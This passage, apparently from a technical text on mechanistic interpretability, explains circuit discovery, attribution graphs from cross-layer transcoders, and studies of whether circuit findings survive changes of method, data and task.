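Prompts also limit what circuit searches can show. The ACDC experiments on indirect objects used 50 examples from a single template, so they can't show whether the circuit handles other sentences. Attribution methods require a corrupted partner for every prompt. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the difficulty of writing good pairs is a main reason circuit searches have mostly stayed with a few standard tasks. Their toolkit can generate the partners and includes two search methods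 that need only normal prompts. Even with automatic pairing, the choice of partner determines which information the circuit has to account for.

The choice of nodes limits what a search can distinguish. In the Python documentation task, one head performs different functions at two token positions. Conmy and colleagues did not give each position its own node, so their graph could not separate the two functions.

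Even a correct list of edges doesn't explain what the components do. One group used ACDC to study how GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". This time they split the nodes by token position, and the search traced a flow of information from the name to "is" and on to the end of the prompt, with an important route through MLP layer 7 at "is". Attention patterns in normal runs matched this flow, since heads at "is" attended to the name and later heads at the end of the prompt attended to "is". Further path patching supported the importance of the route. But the route doesn't show what MLP layer 7 does with the information it receives.

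A factual-recall circuit would be ambiguous in the same way as the routes found by attention knockout, because an edge from "Needle" to a later head could carry the city or only the landmark's identity. In GPT-2 Small, an edge from an MLP layer combines the output of 3,072 neurons, and the search gives it a single score.

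## Attribution graphs built from interpretable features

A circuit search that uses single neurons as nodes gives more detail than one that uses whole MLP layers, but the neurons can be just as hard to interpret. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads and MLP layers also play unrelated roles in different texts. A search may therefore correctly find that a neuron matters for "Seattle" without showing which of its roles is involved.

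The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. Here are three features sharing two neurons, whose activations can be negative in this example:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 1 | 0 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's row. If only "Seattle" is present, the dot products with the three rows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into zero. The same works for the other two features. If "Seattle" and "baseball" are present together, the dot product for each is only 0.5. The model can therefore represent extra features as long as few of them occur at once, but neuron 1 now responds to all three.

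Weights can still store facts under superposition. Beckmann points out that a matrix can map the direction for Michael Jordan to the direction for basketball. The association is then between directions instead of individual neurons, so a researcher has to find the directions first.

### A sparse substitute for the MLP layers

Sparse autoencoders find such directions, but they describe what a vector contains, not how an MLP layer computed it. A transcoder instead learns to predict the layer's output from its input. It has very many units, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token. Each unit is a feature, which researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, much as Geva and colleagues did with neurons.

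Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer transcoder at Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a(l) = JumpReLU( W_enc(l) x(l) )

ŷ(l) = Σ_{k≤l} W_dec(k→l) a(k)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) contains that layer's feature activations, and ŷ(l) is the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

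The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The largest versions had these properties:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

These errors build up when the transcoder replaces every MLP layer at once. The resulting model's top prediction matched that of the original 18-layer model in about half of the cases where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

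### Matching the model on one prompt

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the substitute match the original exactly. They run the original model and fix the substitute's attention patterns and normalisation divisors at the values from that run. They also add an error term at every layer and token position. If the MLP layer outputs 5.0 in some direction and the transcoder gives 4.2, the error term is 0.8.

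The substitute now matches the model's output on this prompt, but only because the error terms correct the difference. Suppose an intervention changes the layer's input so that the real MLP layer would output 2.0 and the transcoder outputs 3.1. The error term is still 0.8, so the substitute outputs 3.9.

The only non-linear steps left are the thresholds of the features. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is therefore a simple product:

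edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

The weight w sums every path from the output of s to the input of t through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. The edges into t sum exactly to its input. Unlike attribution patching, which only estimates the effects of patches, these edges are exact, though only for the substitute and not for the model.

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph by each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If M is the resulting matrix, the total influence over paths of every length is:

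B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

For example, if a "Texas" feature supplies 40% of the input to the answer and a "Dallas" feature supplies 50% of the input to "Texas", then "Dallas" has a 20% influence on the answer through "Texas". The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, which typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

The graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

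### From one fact to two

For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph for the 18-layer model had two main paths to "basketball". One began at "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, including football. The other began at Jordan's name and promoted basketball while suppressing football. When the researchers suppressed either the Jordan features or the sport features in the original model, support for "basketball" fell sharply, but the other group of features changed much less. This resembles the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B.

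Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which combines two facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". The model could first identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it could associate Dallas directly with Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features then supported features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct edges from the Dallas features to "Austin".

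To check this in the original model, the researchers set one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

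The researchers then tried to change the intermediate step. They built a graph for the same question about Oakland and identified the California features in it. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, though some of those where the replacement was not a US state needed a stronger intervention.

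The swap is good evidence that the model can use its representation of a U.S. state to find the capital, since a direct link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento". It doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through the Texas features and how much through the direct edges. The researchers also often had to set features well outside their normal range to change an answer, possibly because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

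Some of these tests are less independent of the graph than they appear. The interventions keep attention patterns fixed and hold MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, so within those layers a direct effect, such as that of Dallas on Texas, is guaranteed to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's final answer as the most important evidence.

### Where the tracing stops

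Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say even those graphs cover only a small part of what the model does on each prompt.

Error terms are one obstacle. They affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so the trace stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure the problem with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that leads back to the prompt's tokens without starting at an error term. The completeness score gives partial credit, by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from tokens and features instead of errors. For one example, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

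| Substitute | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Even with the better substitute, 39% of the influence on the answer started at error terms. Error terms can be a much bigger problem in unusual text. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

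Because attention is frozen, the graph includes the information that heads move between tokens but not why the heads attend where they do. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the predicted "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the central step in an induction head.

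This can also hide the recall of a fact. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active just after that letter in the list of options, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found that features for correct answers were crucial, but they could only guess how these features directed attention.

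They suggest tracing each attention score to pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. The 2026 studies by Franco and colleagues and by Bushnaq and colleagues do trace attention, but only in small models and without transcoder features.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin.

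### One prompt and an imperfect substitute

An attribution graph for one prompt, together with successful interventions, can show that a mechanism exists. The Dallas experiment is evidence that the model takes a two-step route on that prompt, but not that it does so for every city. Looking for the same features on other prompts may not show whether it does, because transcoders often split one idea into many narrow features. For example, across twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no feature was active on all of them.

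Researchers can also calculate prompt-independent weights between features. For two features connected directly through the residual stream, the weight is the dot product of what the first writes and what the second reads. With millions of features, many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. Scaling each weight by how often the two features are active together removes many of these spurious links, but it can hide cases where one feature keeps another inactive.

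A more basic problem is that the transcoder learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, but may do so through different steps than the MLPs use. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, but could hide a real process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer.

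Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict the original model's behavior by removing features one at a time on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the substitute model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but they differed more in later layers. Explanations that rely on a long chain of features are therefore less reliable than a link between nearby layers.

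### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

Working out by hand which features in a graph relate to a fact takes a lot of time. In September 2026, Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, proposed changing the fact and looking at which features change with it. They used Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and an existing cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features. For the Eiffel Tower, the method works as follows:

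1. Build an attribution graph for the answer "Paris" in the original model.
2. Use MEMIT, the multi-layer successor to rank-one editing, to change the answer to "Rome". Build a second graph for "Rome" with the same prompt and transcoder.
3. Compare each feature's activation before the edit, a, with its activation afterwards, a':

   δ = (a' − a) / max(a, a')

A value of 1 means that the feature appeared with the edit, and −1 means that it disappeared.
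4. Measure how much activations change on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not affect. Optionally discard features that change by less than the 99th percentile of those changes.
5. Rank the remaining features by the size of δ times the change in their influence on the answer.

The filter in step 4 greatly reduces the share of features counted as appearing or disappearing after an edit. Across 500 edits from CounterFact, features that appeared made up 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graph without the filter and 14.0% with it. Features that disappeared made up 27.2% of the nodes in the original graph without the filter and 3.2% with it.

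Friedman and Song then tested groups of selected features in the unedited model. They amplified features that had appeared, to raise the new answer's logit, and suppressed or reversed ones that had disappeared, to lower the old answer's logit. As a comparison, they used the same number of features ranked only by their influence in the relevant graph. For the top 5% across 24 edits, the changes in logit, relative to the average over the vocabulary, were:

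| Test | Circuit-Diff | Influence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no filter | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, with filter | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no filter | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, with filter | −24.8 | −35.3 |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the best strength and range of layers for each group. Circuit-Diff was better at finding features that promote the new answer. For features that support the original fact, which matter more for explaining recall, ranking by influence worked about as well as Circuit-Diff or better. Single features chosen by either method usually had little effect.

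In the Eiffel Tower example, features active on text about the Louvre and the French Revolution disappeared, while features for Roman emperors, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy appeared. The researchers didn't write new labels for the features. They inferred these meanings from existing displays of the texts that most activate each feature and the words it promotes. They take the changes as a sign that the method finds knowledge related to a place as well as its name.

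The positions of these features are harder to interpret. Many of the new features were at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in layers 7–10, within the range that MEMIT edits, so they may only show where MEMIT changed the weights. One feature from this range ranked near the top for 12 of 25 mostly unrelated edits, and Friedman and Song suggest that it tracks the editing process itself. The features that disappeared were mainly at the end of the prompt in layers 15–25, where the model produces its answer, so they don't show which weights had stored "Paris".

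The edit also makes the transcoder less accurate, because the transcoder was trained to imitate the original MLP layers. In 20 trials with one edit each, the replacement score on the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed noticeably on prompts about other subjects. Some of the difference between the two graphs may therefore come from the transcoder's errors rather than the changed fact.

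The problem gets worse as edits accumulate. On edited prompts, the replacement score was 0.47 after one edit, 0.36 after ten and about 0.35 after 1,000. Over the same range, the number of active features per token rose nearly sevenfold. Friedman and Song trained the transcoder further on the edited model, but after a single edit this recovered very little of the lost score. After 50 or more edits, the extra training changed the transcoder so much that they could no longer separate the effects of this training from those of the edits, so they made only one edit per model in their main experiments.

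## Whether circuit findings survive a change of method, data or task

Every circuit and attribution graph described so far depends on choices that another researcher could reasonably make differently, such as which prompts to use, what to substitute for removed components and how to score the result. A finding about the model should hold when those choices change. Studies from 2024 to 2026 tested this, and many of the circuits they examined changed a great deal.

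### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a behaviour has only one circuit, as researchers often imply when they write about "the" circuit. They used networks small enough to list every possible circuit. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if no conflicting explanation meets the same criteria.

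One of their networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

A mechanistic explanation should reveal which of these the network uses, and in which neurons.

The researchers first took the approach of most circuit studies, finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for every way of assigning logic gates to its neurons that fitted the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

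They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

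These counts include many near-duplicates. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately, and so does the same algorithm placed in different neurons. But the network also passed the test for two different algorithms, and those explanations do conflict. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so it is unclear how far the result applies to these models. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. They did find fewer explanations in networks that had to compute several logic gates at once, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. A language model has to do far more than compute a few logic gates, which may leave less room for alternative explanations.

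### One circuit, many scores

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores depending on how researchers measure faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. It then rescored the 26-head circuit for indirect objects, which originally kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

Replacing individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing activations at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which tests specific edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, which means that on this measure the circuit favours the correct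 name more strongly than the full model does.

The order of averaging matters too. In this made-up example, the numbers are logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 80% or 125% |

Dividing the averages gives 80%, while averaging the two percentages gives 125%. The circuit is far from the model on both prompts, but a reader couldn't tell that from either figure. The real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts. The study reports similar results for other circuits, including the one that Nanda and colleagues used to study athletes and their sports.

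It also explains why ACDC had recovered the circuits of two small compiled transformers perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but poorly when it used activations from other prompts. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". Its attention head uses one incoming edge only for the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Activations from another prompt preserve this information, so the edge seems unnecessary, while zeros destroy it, so the edge seems essential. When the study compared the search results with the edges that are necessary when activations come from other prompts, all three search methods recovered the circuits perfectly. Which circuit is correct therefore depends partly on what replaces the activations, even when the program is known exactly.

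### Thousands of defensible analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) repeated the circuit search for many combinations of choices. He was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst using the same tools reached a different conclusion.

A single-author preprint from August 2026 examines one task, indirect object identification, in GPT-2 Small. Every setting came from published work, and the analysis plan was fixed in advance. The settings covered the search objective, the replacement values, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the sample of prompts. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required score, so 7,561 remained.

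A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. If n_c of the N circuits lead to claim c, the share of pairs with different claims is:

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

For example, if six of ten circuits lead to one claim and four to another, F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 53%. In Mahale's data, F was 73.2%. The most common claim, at 41.1%, was that the circuit is distributed and in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it is sparse and in the late layers.

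Agreeing on one choice in advance would help only a little:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement values | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The circuits themselves also had little in common. In the median pair, 4% of the edges found in either circuit were in both.

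Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. In about 18% of pairs, one circuit had 10 edges and the other 10,000, so they could not overlap by more than 0.1%. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the claims still differed in 27.5% of pairs. The rate for random circuits was 42.3%, so the searches do find something about the model.

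That figure also averages two very different groups. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same claim, while at each smaller size the claims differed in 34–58% of pairs. One of the four metrics accounts for just over half of the surviving circuits, because it rejected almost no circuits while the others rejected 63–78%. When the preprint appeared, Mahale had planned but not yet run a repeat on Pythia-160M, so nobody knows whether other models and tasks would give similar numbers.

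### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Two circuits with few edges in common could carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in a simple copying task. The prompt contains a sequence of random words, some distracting words, and then the beginning of the first sequence again, and the model has to produce the next word. The researchers kept the task the same but drew the words from four groups, based on how common they were in the training text, and used a fifth, mixed group as a control.

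One study ran ACDC three times for each word-frequency group in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting 75 circuits differed in structure, and those for rarer words tended to be larger. But circuits found on one group also worked on the others, so the structural differences do not by themselves show that the model copies rare words by a special mechanism. In all models except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups were enough to keep at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same group also returned different edges, so much of the variation came from the search.

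A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the models used different components for the two tasks, and the same tests detected the difference.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits can hide such differences. If a search selects one of the 50 edges leaving a head, many evaluations keep all 50. Keeping the extra edges raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

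Mahale tested the same idea on his own circuits and reached the opposite conclusion. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Some agreement is expected by chance, since two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right.

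This is weaker evidence against equivalence than it seems. Mahale's smallest circuits were right on only about half the prompts, which is no better than guessing if the choice is between two names. We can learn little about whether two good circuits work alike by comparing two that can't do the task. His largest circuits were right on about 95% of prompts, so their kappa depends on the few prompts that either circuit gets wrong.

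Makou and colleagues changed the words but used one search method, and their circuits performed well. They found similar results when they repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement. Mahale changed the method and kept many circuits that performed poorly. Together, the results suggest that good circuits found by one method can differ in their edges without differing in function. It remains open whether this also holds for good circuits found by different methods. Makou and colleagues also did not test for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

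### Circuits that serve every task

A stable circuit could still reveal little about a task if the model depends on the same components for everything. Li and Subramani tested this with five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and easy and hard school science questions.

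For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's components and kept the top 10%. The circuit for a task consists of the components that appear for at least half of its prompts. They measured consistency as the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. To measure specificity, they zeroed circuits and compared the resulting losses of accuracy:

specificity gap = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

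If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point. The addition circuit is then clearly important for addition, but no more so than the circuits for other tasks. The results for two scoring methods were:

| Nodes | Scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
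| Heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt but are hardly specific to their task. Circuits of neurons are much more specific, but few of the same neurons appear from one prompt to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

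The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. With integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%.

MLP layers take part in almost everything a model does, which partly explains the lack of specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP layers, and zeroing several of them would damage most abilities. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced the components' outputs with averages instead of zeros. But they compared only sets of nodes, so they couldn't distinguish two tasks that use the same components through different connections.

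The researchers also consider the possibility that models generalise by reusing the same operations for many purposes. The shared components would then be worth studying for their own sake, but this would not support the claim that such a circuit explains a particular task. When the researchers removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's, the damage was clearly task-specific only for addition, where accuracy fell by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

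### When prediction and control are enough

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only valid one, and may be good enough if it lets people predict and change what the model does. Méloux and colleagues discuss this position and note that researchers have already used it to defend a search method. Critics had argued that the method's interventions could work through pathways the model does not normally use, and its defenders replied that the explanations still supported prediction and control.

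This reply works for the XOR network because all 85 circuits predict the network's output perfectly, and each of the 159 matches also predicts what happens when someone changes the relevant neurons. A person who only wants to use the network has no reason to choose among them.

Circuits in language models often fail tests of prediction and control. The circuit for indirect objects, for example, doesn't reproduce most of GPT-2 Small's mistakes. Control is also imprecise if removing the circuit for one task harms other tasks about as much. Li and Subramani point out that this could affect fact editing, because a matrix changed to alter one fact may also support unrelated tasks. Accepting several explanations means that none has to be unique, but each must still pass the tests of prediction and control.

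### When the score prefers the worse circuit

When several circuits are available, researchers usually choose the one with the highest faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether that circuit is the one that best reproduces the model's behaviour. They compared circuits of equal size, so that a larger circuit could not do better simply by including more of the model.

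The faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's on 100 prompts, where lower was better. The behavioural test used another 100 prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, except on Greater-Than, where it counted valid years. This test always replaced the removed signals with signals from other prompts. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on the behavioural test.

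They ran four search methods on four tasks with previously studied circuits: indirect objects, Greater-Than, Python documentation and acronyms. Each method ran 30 times per task. The table gives the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss in behavioural performance from following the score in brackets:

| Search method | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
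| With integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned edge masks | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Removing everything outside a circuit also changes what the remaining components receive. Suppose a component in the circuit takes two inputs, a from inside the circuit and b from outside it, and outputs max(0, a + b − 1). On the original prompt, a = 1 and b = 0.8:

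| Source of b | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Another prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

The component no longer works as it does in the full model, even though the component and its input from the circuit are unchanged. Another circuit that depends less on b may score better for this reason alone.

To test the explanation, the researchers chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their values from the full model. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the correction also held on prompts they had not used to find it. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. However, the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and restored signals can supply information the circuit could not compute itself. The experiment therefore shows that the outside signals can determine which circuit ranks higher, but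 not how many misrankings they cause.

Context distortion is also unlikely to fully explain the results in the "other prompts" column, because the score and the behavioural test use the same kind of replacement there. The score and the test also measure different things. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "Mary", a probability of 60% and "John" 40%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a divergence of only 0.02 but gets the answer wrong, while one that gives them 95% and 5% has a divergence of 0.56 but gets it right.

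Chance probably plays a part as well. An average loss of one or two points corresponds to one or two of the 100 test prompts, so some of these pairs might change order on a new sample. Chance is less likely to explain the larger losses with zeros. In a separate experiment, the researchers swapped parts of known circuits for other components. On Greater-Than, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs with zeros, with an average loss of 25.5 points, compared with 4.4% and 1.2 points when using signals from other prompts.

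### Planted circuits as a check

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model. InterpBench avoids this problem by providing small transformers built to contain a known circuit. Geng and colleagues repeated their comparisons on ten of these models.

Resampling appears fairly reliable. In comparisons between the planted circuit and versions with some of its edges swapped, the score misranked at most 9.3% of pairs in any model, and the average loss was always below 0.4 points. Using zeros instead was much less reliable. In one model, the score misranked 71.7% of such pairs, with an average loss of 61 points.

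Planted circuits also show that a circuit can match a model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. On nine of the ten models, the circuits found with integrated gradients agreed with the full model more often on average than the planted circuit did. On the tenth, both agreed with it perfectly. Judging by agreement alone, a researcher who didn't know which circuit was planted would have had no reason to prefer it.

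Even a known circuit must be converted carefully before it can serve as a standard. InterpBench lists circuits by their nodes, and copying only the listed edges can leave out part of what those nodes do. One planted circuit had 30 listed edges but needed 587 to reproduce its original outputs. Models with planted circuits may also be easier cases than real ones. Across the four search methods, using signals from other prompts, the score misranked 8.7% of pairs in InterpBench and 18.0% in the tasks with previously studied circuits.

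### Rules for auditing circuits

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared rules for checking such claims. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made it impossible to compare their results directly.

They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism at any time, instead of scattering them across forums and private messages. Rules that prove useful there would become written guidelines, and a tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Early examples of guidelines include trying several sets of corrupted prompts, reporting failures as well as successes, and running the method on a randomised model to check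 that it finds nothing. They compare the guidelines to the reporting standards for gene-activity experiments in biology, and warn against treating them as proof that a study is correct.

Other proposals come from statistics. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), by three of the researchers who counted the XOR explanations, treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the sampled prompts and the analysis as well as the model. Researchers would then report the estimate's uncertainty, which they seldom do now. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests measuring how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for, much as statisticians report the share of variance a regression explains. It also recommends correcting for the number of components tested, since some will look important by chance when researchers search through thousands of neurons.

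For official documentation, Mahale proposes that the analyst list every defensible setting, cite a source for each, run them all, and report the share that lead to the most common claim. If an auditor accepts 20% disagreement, that claim must account for at least 80% of the results. In Mahale's own experiment, the most common claim accounted for 41.1%. The analyst would not have to choose the best setting but would still have to decide which settings are defensible, and a narrow list would make almost any claim look stable.

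Shared rules would make studies easier to compare, but they could also lead everyone to the same mistake. Geng and colleagues repeated their comparisons with logit difference and probability difference in place of KL divergence. Among the circuits found for the four previously studied tasks, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so requiring the scores to agree would not have caught these errors.
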